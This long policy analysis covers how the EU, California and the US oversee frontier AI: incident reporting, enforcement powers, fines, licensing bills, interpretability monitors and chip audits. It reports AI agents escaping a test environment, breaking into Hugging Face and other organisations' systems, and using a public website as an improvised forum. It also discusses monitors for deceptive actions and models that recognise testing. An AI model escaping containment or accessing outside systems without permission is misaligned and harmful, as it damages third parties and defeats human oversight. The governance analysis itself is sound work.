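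The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. This makes it harder to argue that the test became a real-world one when the models reached Hugging Face, because the definition describes a planned exercise and nobody planned the escape. Read literally, the Act would impose duties on a company that arranges a careful trial with the public but exempt one whose containment fails. A court would have good reason to avoid such a perverse result.

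The preamble helps a court do so. It says a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and the word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models they never release may still fall under the Act.

The exemption may not apply in this case, because it covers only activity before a model goes on the market. The DIGITAL SME Alliance says that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, but MLex describes the models as unreleased. If Sol went on sale after the test, OpenAI has a stronger case for the exemption.

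The breach was probably reportable, given the Code and the preamble. But the argument for reporting would be much weaker in a future case that involved only unreleased models from a company that had not signed the Code. A gap in the law there would be serious, because the most capable models are often the unreleased ones.

### What Brussels knew and when

European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", in a statement that Foo and Asharq Al-Awsat carried. Euractiv and Herbosch also report that OpenAI notified the AI Office. The officials' account contradicts a member of the European Parliament, who complained that Brussels had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog. Officials could have read about the attack in Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, but the notice did not identify OpenAI.

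The complaint fits the RubyGems case much better. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only what seems to be its worst case.

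A narrow reading of the Act's reporting duty may be lawful. If OpenAI is right that its agents only fetched public information from RubyGems, there was little to report. But the AI Office needs the facts to check this, and under the Act the company first decides whether they are serious enough to report. Earlier that month, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI then published further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework to report such cases faster.

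### Inquiries, possible proceedings and a lawsuit

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after both July disclosures. In October the tech commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests for information (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). The requests covered monitoring, outside evaluation and security. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

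The Commission followed up with the companies in November, four months after the Hugging Face breach. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU had been affected. A regulator with a working reporting system would already have had at least a rough answer to both questions.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission was more guarded, saying that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

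This framing would be shrewd because a provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks does not depend on whether anything counts as a serious incident, so the Commission could avoid arguing about injuries and property. It would still have to overcome the research exemption, and the companies would surely contest that in court.

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires a company to report an AI agent's breakout. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Federal hacking law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. It requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that the responsible party is hard to identify when an agent acts by itself.

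California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the breach. A lawsuit can do more than an incident report, because it can force a company to hand over evidence and can end in penalties or a court order, but it is slower. An incident report would have been due within 15 days of discovery. By the time the state sued, other agents had broken into other organisations, and each company had decided for itself whom to tell.

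### Reporting before anyone is hurt

In aviation, "serious incident" means almost the opposite of what it means in the AI Act. The international rules for air accident investigation define it as an event with a high probability of an accident, such as two airliners passing far too close together. It differs from an accident only in its result. Investigators want these events reported because the cause may still be present even though everyone landed safely.

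An authority that hears only about injuries learns very slowly. Suppose that one escape in a hundred hurts somebody, and that escapes are independent. After 50 escapes, the chance that the authority has received no report at all is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

It would probably have no reports on file, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that containment was working. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but a lower one would lengthen the period without reports.

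Requiring a report of every odd thing an agent does would be useless, because agents take so many actions that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. This is the usual argument for a high threshold, but legislators could choose one between reporting every oddity and reporting only deaths. For example, they could require a report whenever a model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. The breaches of this kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had acknowledged by the end of November affected about a dozen organisations. An office with a handful of staff could read a dozen reports, though the true number of breaches may be larger.

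Companies also have a fair point that, in the first days after a breach, they may not know what their agents did. The Code handles this sensibly by calling for a short first report, with updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

The 2026 breaches are good evidence that definitions based on injury miss events an overseer would want to know about, but weak evidence about what a broader definition would achieve. The Commission heard about the July incidents before the two companies announced them, but did not put formal questions to the companies until October, partly because its powers were only just starting. The known cases also do not show how companies behave when disclosure would seriously harm them, since the cases that stayed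 hidden are missing from the record.

Unless companies volunteer more than the law requires, California's first yearly summary of reported incidents may not mention any of the breaches of 2026.

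## Making a company change course

By early December 2026, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, but it had not ordered either company to change anything. It has had the power to order changes since 2 August, and can also take a model off the European market. California can seek penalties, but SB 53 doesn't let any official order a company to withdraw a model.

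### Four steps in Europe

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Officials will usually exercise them in order, because each can produce evidence for the next.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Time limits |
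|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A legal basis and a stated purpose | The Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
| Required measures (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate"; for risk mitigation, also an evaluation that raised serious concern | None |
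| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the company to answer; five years for the Commission to act |

Requesting documents is the first step and requires the least proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials don't have to suspect a breach before they ask. A company remains responsible for wrong or incomplete answers even if its lawyers supplied them. It can gain some time by ignoring a request, however. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can then send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

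Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to Uuk, the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, so a quick consultation would have to be in writing. Under its procedural rules of July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can then demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company can't learn the tests.

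On paper, the Commission has at least as much technical access as METR or Apollo Research has negotiated. It may have trouble hiring such groups, though, because when it judges an outside expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider in the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but few qualified evaluators have no such ties.

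At the third step, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, so the most drastic measures have the lower written threshold. Officials would be unwise to rely on this difference, because EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and a judge would surely ask why they had removed a model without testing it.

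Many cases will probably end before the Commission issues an order. During a *structured dialogue*, a provider in the systemic-risk tier can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter. This saves months of argument but lets the company write the first draft of its own remedy. A promise to "strengthen containment as appropriate" would be as hard to enforce as the vague language in many safety frameworks.

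A fine requires the most procedure. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow a written response of up to 50 pages plus annexes. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Enforcement against the pace of releases

The Act doesn't say how long most of this should take. Suppose a company gets four weeks to answer a request, and officials spend another four reading the answers and asking about the gaps. An evaluation as long as METR's work at Anthropic would add eleven weeks, and a dialogue about remedies perhaps four more. The Commission would order its first change after 23 weeks.

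By then, the company may have replaced the model. In late July, OpenAI's flagship was Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. A slow order can still be useful if it concerns the company's practices. A stronger test environment would also contain the next model, whereas a restriction on Sol alone would soon have little effect.

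The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists the July rules as in force from 10 August. Under these rules, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

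Interim measures are probably the only route fast enough for an emergency. But they require an apparent breach, so they would not cover a dangerous model whose provider seemed to have followed every rule. A company could also challenge their use, because Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine but doesn't mention interim measures.

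The Commission also does not intend to intervene while a company is still testing a model. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that an unnamed official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market. Even if the courts accept this reading, which some lawyers dispute, the Commission could act against an unreleased model only after its containment had failed.

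### What the penalties are worth

The maximum European fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For a hypothetical developer with $30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $900 million, or about eleven days of sales. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about 0.003 per cent of the same developer's annual revenue. The state would have to prove 900 separate violations to match the maximum European fine.

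Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely the company thinks the fine is. Suppose an extra round of safety tests would delay a model by two weeks, and the model brings in $10 billion a year. The delay costs about $385 million in sales. If the company expects a 50 per cent chance of a $900 million fine for skipping the tests, its expected loss is $450 million, so it should run them. At 25 per cent, the expected loss is $225 million, which is less than the delay would cost. A California penalty of $1 million would not affect the decision even if certain, though a lawsuit there could still bring bad publicity.

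Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover helps fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1 per cent of its current turnover.

Fines also help the Commission enforce its other powers, including withdrawal, but 3 per cent is a modest sanction for refusing a recall. If the $30 billion developer made a fifth of its sales in Europe, it could in theory ignore an order to withdraw a model, keep selling it and cover the $900 million fine with about 55 days of European revenue. Open defiance is unlikely, because the Commission could probably fine the developer again for continuing, and few businesses would build on a product whose sale was illegal.

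### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", three weeks after its powers began. Cornelißen quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as describing two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies. According to Euractiv, it had picked developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions. It sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

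Tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have avoided a formal request at first because they were already talking to the AI Office. By mid-October, the news service MLex had reported that both companies and Meta had received questions, according to Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, who was interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

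On its help pages for the Act, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Engineers may well speak more freely in a meeting than in a document that lawyers have checked. But the fine for misleading answers probably applies only to formal requests, and outsiders can't see what the dialogues achieve. A company that wants to delay also has an incentive to prolong them.

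Providers learned from the requests that the preparation period was over. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model falls in the systemic-risk tier, drafted its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers in the systemic-risk tier got extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler has a commercial interest in making the requests sound demanding, but the duties behind them had already applied for a year.

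The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. The firm that sells the CV-ranking tool could use the last of these if its model supplier refused to explain the model's limits. The office can't watch everything, so complaints like this may be among its best leads.

On 11 September, Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had the legal powers to enforce the Act, but in practice it had gone no further than questioning the two companies by early December. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as too weak, including on companies' measures against losing control of their models.

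### Thirty-six people

The EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 commercial power reactors, or about 30 staff per reactor. If a dozen companies have models in the systemic-risk tier, the EU unit has three staff per company.

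The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American agency also licenses reactors and regulates radioactive material in hospitals and industry, while the AI Office has other units. But reactors change little from year to year, and their inspectors can use methods refined over decades.

The European unit's 36 people could still do useful work. METR's review at Anthropic took two or three full-time staff eleven weeks. If half of the unit worked on evaluations in teams of three, it could run six at once, or about 28 a year, each covering roughly one important question at one company. That would be far more outside checking than any developer gets now, if the staff were as skilled as METR's.

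Finding skilled staff is the harder constraint, because EU salaries are a fraction of what frontier developers pay senior researchers, and a good evaluator can move to a company at any time. The Commission can partly make up for this with its scientific panel and a standing list of outside experts. ENISA's tests also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two companies presumably gave ENISA access voluntarily, and could withdraw it if the results became embarrassing.

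National authorities were further behind. The deadline for telling the Commission which body would be their single contact point was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao Ya (2026) in Yicai. The delay matters little for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises, and the postponed high-risk rules give governments more time. But national authorities already share responsibility for the bans and transparency rules (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), so someone with a complaint about an unlabelled deepfake could have trouble finding the right office.

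California has no specialist AI regulator and divides the work among its Office of Emergency Services, Department of Technology and Attorney General. State lawyers can hire technical experts for a case, but they are a poor substitute for staff who have followed the same company for years and would notice if its explanations changed.

### Pressure from Washington

The Commission's rules for the most capable models apply mostly to American companies, and the American government may object when the Commission enforces them. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the next month over its advertising business, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. The Commission can therefore still act under trade pressure, but each decision risks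 retaliation, which gives cautious officials another reason to wait.

European businesses also depend on the companies the Commission would punish. If officials recalled a model that hundreds of products rely on, the CV-ranking firm and its 200 customers would lose their tool. The US government can also interrupt the supply. Cornelißen cites the American blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable, and advises software teams to make it easy to switch models. If more European firms followed that advice, the Commission could threaten a recall more credibly.

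In the United States, the dispute is over whether states may regulate AI companies at all. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override many of them. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms probably makes Congress less likely to pass a law that simply cancels state rules. Until courts or Congress settle the dispute, though, a company that California sues can argue that federal policy displaces the state's law, and even a weak argument could delay a case past several model releases.

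### How far to go

In November, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. By Uuk's account, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify information from providers, such as their training compute and test results. They argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

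The contrary view is that heavy enforcement would keep useful models out of Europe. Even a company that stayed in the European market could cause harm by releasing each model there a few months late. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its main concern was data protection. Delay would be especially harmful in cybersecurity, because attackers elsewhere could use a new model to find software flaws before security teams at European hospitals and banks had access to it.

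Some companies are more likely than others to withdraw their models from Europe. A developer with $6 billion of European sales is unlikely to give them up to avoid a possible $900 million fine. A smaller developer with $500 million in revenue, only $10 million of it from Europe, might sensibly leave, because a single maximum fine would exceed its annual European sales. Heavy fines could therefore drive out smaller competitors while the largest companies stay.

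Market removal also does less for safety than its rank as the most severe measure suggests. It stops sales in Europe, but the company can keep running the model in California, and an agent running there can attack a server in Paris. It also does little about a model whose weights are public, because thousands of people may already have copies. A narrower restriction, such as blocking a model from acting as an agent until the company fixes its monitoring, would disrupt European users less and make clear what the company must do to have the restriction lifted.

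The letter's signatories are right that the Commission should go beyond questions, and an evaluation is the best next step. It would leave the product on sale, so the argument about losing useful models hardly applies. It would also give officials the evidence they need before they can require a company to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission could start by testing whether the companies' monitors catch as much misbehaviour as the companies claimed in their answers.

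## Licensing, technical tools and other means of oversight

A licensing law would require a company to justify putting a model on the market, whereas under the AI Act the European Commission has to justify taking it off. Members of Congress proposed AI licensing laws in late 2026, while other reformers see more promise in tools for inspecting models and chips, in lawsuits, or in rules borrowed from banking. The five questions about an overseer apply to these alternatives too.

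### How medicines get a licence

An American drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people, and again to sell it. Before the trials, the company sends the FDA its laboratory results and a trial plan, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. After the trials, its application to sell the drug must provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that the drug works, and show that it is safe enough for its intended use. The FDA's statisticians can reanalyse the data, and its inspectors can visit the clinics that ran the trials.

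This system does well on most of the five questions. Every new drug needs approval, so nobody has to estimate its danger before deciding whether the law applies. A company that withholds data gets no licence, and the FDA can withdraw a licence later. Its weak point is timing, because rare side effects often appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Even a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand, by the earlier formula for clean test results. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

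Licensing also changes what happens when an agency has too few staff. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a staff shortage delays good drugs along with bad ones. AI models, good or bad, stay on sale even if the AI Office never reviews them.

### Licensing without a law

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). This resembles licensing, but Congress has not voted for it, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

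By July, officials seemed to be going further. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

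The administration finished a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could bring American companies into conflict with the AI Office, which has a legal right to test their models.

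An unwritten licence can work quickly, since few companies want to defy the White House. But a company that hasn't seen the criteria can't prepare for them, and has no clear grounds for appeal if officials object to its model. Officials could also favour a friendly company without outsiders being able to prove it.

### The bills in Congress and Amodei's plan

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

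Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it began in July as a bipartisan bill that scaled duties to the developer's size and set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. A September Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December proposals cancels stronger state rules.

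Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law requiring every company to accept them.

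The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim thinks these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call this the strongest of the three, and its coverage of internal use is a good reason to agree. Its schedule is poor, however, because although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028.

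In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Trump's order to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's framework, published at the same time (2026), would cover models based on their capabilities, with revenue and spending thresholds to bring in very large developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* lists its duties, including a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. An assignment system would stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator.

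In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also called for the government to have the power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find a fault before the model can pass it on to its successor. METR's review at Anthropic took eleven weeks (77 days), so a similar review would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one or the 30 days in Trump's order.

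Probably none of these plans would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A licence requirement for releasing a model has no effect while the company is still testing it, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The SAFE AI Act's checks before internal use would apply earlier, but a model can also escape during those checks.

The first stage of drug approval suits this problem better, because the FDA reviews the plan for an experiment before anyone takes the drug. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes similar steps for AI. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, like those for nuclear power plants. Eventually, they might need approval. An authority could also ask for a safety case for a test environment before a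 developer puts a model with strong hacking skills into it.

### Objections to licensing

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means an industry controls its regulator or uses the rules to keep competitors out. An approval process that costs $10 million and takes three months will hardly affect a company with $30 billion in revenue, but it may prevent a start-up with $20 million in the bank from ever launching. Exempting small developers solves this problem, but then the law won't cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

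The largest AI companies want different rules, which counts against the idea that they have written one plan for their own benefit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one. Anthropic may still gain from strict rules, but those rules can also benefit the public. Regulatory capture is more likely later, when an agency that needs experts hires them from the companies it licenses.

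Licensing would also delay useful models, and officials may be too cautious. They will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but the people a useful model would have helped may never find out that it was held back for six months.

The most serious objection to licensing is that nobody knows what test a model should have to pass. In a drug trial, researchers can count how many patients recover, but the Institute for Security and Technology finds that most of what a testing regime for frontier models needs, including defined thresholds and institutions to do the assessments, does not exist yet. An agency that had to decide without an agreed test would either approve almost everything or rely on officials' instincts.

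Published weights create another difficulty, because neither withdrawing a licence nor ordering a recall removes the copies that people have downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for under $200. A licensing agency would therefore have to get its first decision right, and judge such a model as if it had no safeguards.

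### Looking inside models

*Interpretability* researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a particular concept or intention, and some tools translate the patterns into ordinary text. Such a tool might show that a model has recognised that it is being tested, even if its answers don't show it.

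In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the interpretability team is turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

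A fairly accurate detector can still give a regulator weak evidence if it looks for something rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 10 of them deceptive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the deceptive ones but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones. It will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. Engineers can use the alerts to decide what to examine next, but an official could hardly withdraw a model because of a single alert.

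Monitors that read an agent's actions and notes can raise an alarm far faster than any inspector, but the company decides how sensitive they are and who sees the results. Interpretability tools need deep access to the model, often including its weights. The European Commission can demand this access, but the American states cannot.

### Checking the chips

Belfield expected frontier training to need ever larger data centres, which are hard to hide. The supply of advanced chips is also easier to control than that of nuclear materials, because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. In Belfield's plan, each advanced chip gets a unique number in a registry, large data centres report how they use their chips, and auditors check the reports. One way to check the reports is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer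 in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

These checks get weaker as training needs less compute. Suppose a company hides a 90-day run in a registered data centre with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, and an auditor challenges 100 chips at random.

| Size of the hidden run | Chips it needs | Chance that the auditor hits at least one |
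|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | about 32,000 | almost 100% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 3,200 | 99.9% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | about 320 | 47% |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs as much compute as the first run today will need only as much as the third in about two and a half years. The auditor could compensate by challenging 1,000 chips. But 320 chips fit into about 40 servers, which a company could keep in a small building that isn't in any registry. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Anthropic's recent compute figures suggest that algorithms have improved significantly.

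Chip checks remain the best way to verify a developer's claims about its training compute, which outsiders have estimated badly. They could also give a government leverage. Belfield proposes making access to large numbers of chips conditional on following the rules, and a developer that lost its chip supply would find it hard to train its next model.

### Liability and insurance

A person who sues over an accident usually has to show that the other side was careless, which is hard when the evidence is in a developer's files. The September Senate draft would have given AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation even though nobody at the developer had planned the attack.

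Liability doesn't depend on a compute threshold that can become outdated, and a court can order a company to hand over documents. But victims can sue only after the harm has occurred, must know whose model caused it, and may wait years for the case to end. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on prevention, though society would gain from spending up to $500 million.

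Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, because an insurer with its own money at stake can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a legal limit. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and they have very few from frontier AI. Black and Baldwin's warning about treating unknown probabilities as known would apply to insurers as much as to regulators.

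### Boards and testing institutes

On 3 December, the six companies that signed the White House accord set dates for its internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

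Four weeks is little time to hire an auditor when so few groups can do the work. The board committees may matter more, because directors can cancel a release or dismiss the chief executive immediately, without proving a breach of any law. But directors answer to shareholders, who would gain from a fast release and bear only part of the harm if it went wrong. Directors also depend on managers for most of their information, and the published commitments do not require them to tell an authority what they find.

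Government testing institutes work for the public but usually have no power over companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its American counterpart, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) says that neither the American institute nor the department's export control bureau can compel companies to report incidents or enforce any rules about them. The American institute's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could tempt staff to soften or exaggerate findings depending on whether the White House likes the company concerned.

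### Buffers on the model of bank capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Under the Basel III rules, which regulators agreed on after the financial crisis, riskier loans require more capital, and authorities can raise the requirement during a credit boom. The rules therefore tighten as risk grows, without a new law each time.

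Mehta wants something similar for the models that AI companies use internally. Each model would get a score for the damage it could do if it misbehaved:

score = C × A × R

The score is the product of C, the model's effective training compute, A, its autonomy, and R, its reach. Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1. A model with a C of 10<sup>26</sup>, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 scores 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the company connects the model to more of its systems and the reach rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold. The company would then have to adopt stronger safeguards, such as a more isolated network, more independent audits or a slower rollout.

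Two other measures adjust the requirement: how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and how many hours experts have spent testing it, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as five hours through the ordinary interface, so 300 hours with full access would outweigh 1,000 hours without it if the testers were equally independent.

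The score is a poor way to detect risk building up across the whole industry, which is the plan's purpose, because Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely used models. If every company doubled the reach of its models, no score would change. If only the leader did, its competitors' scores would fall by half even though their models had not changed. Capability tests serve as a separate trigger and would catch some of this risk, but a fixed scale would be better.

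The comparison with banks is also limited, because capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, while extra testing helps only if it finds the fault that later causes harm. The best feature of the plan may be how it would act on what testers find. A government clearinghouse would pass reports to working groups that had agreed in advance how to respond, for instance by cutting a model off from the network. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, so companies would not have to comply at first.

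### How the means depend on each other

| Means | Covers the right systems? | Informs the authority? | Allows checking? | Works in time? | Compels a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk-based law | Partly: lists and compute thresholds miss some dangerous models | Partly: companies write the documents | In the EU, on paper; state officials have no right to test | Poorly: most reporting duties wait for serious harm | The EU can order changes but hasn't; California can seek penalties |
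| Licensing | Yes for releases; internal use only if the law includes it | Yes: no data, no licence | Partly: nobody has agreed on a test | Partly: approval comes early, but rare faults appear later | Yes, except for weights already published |
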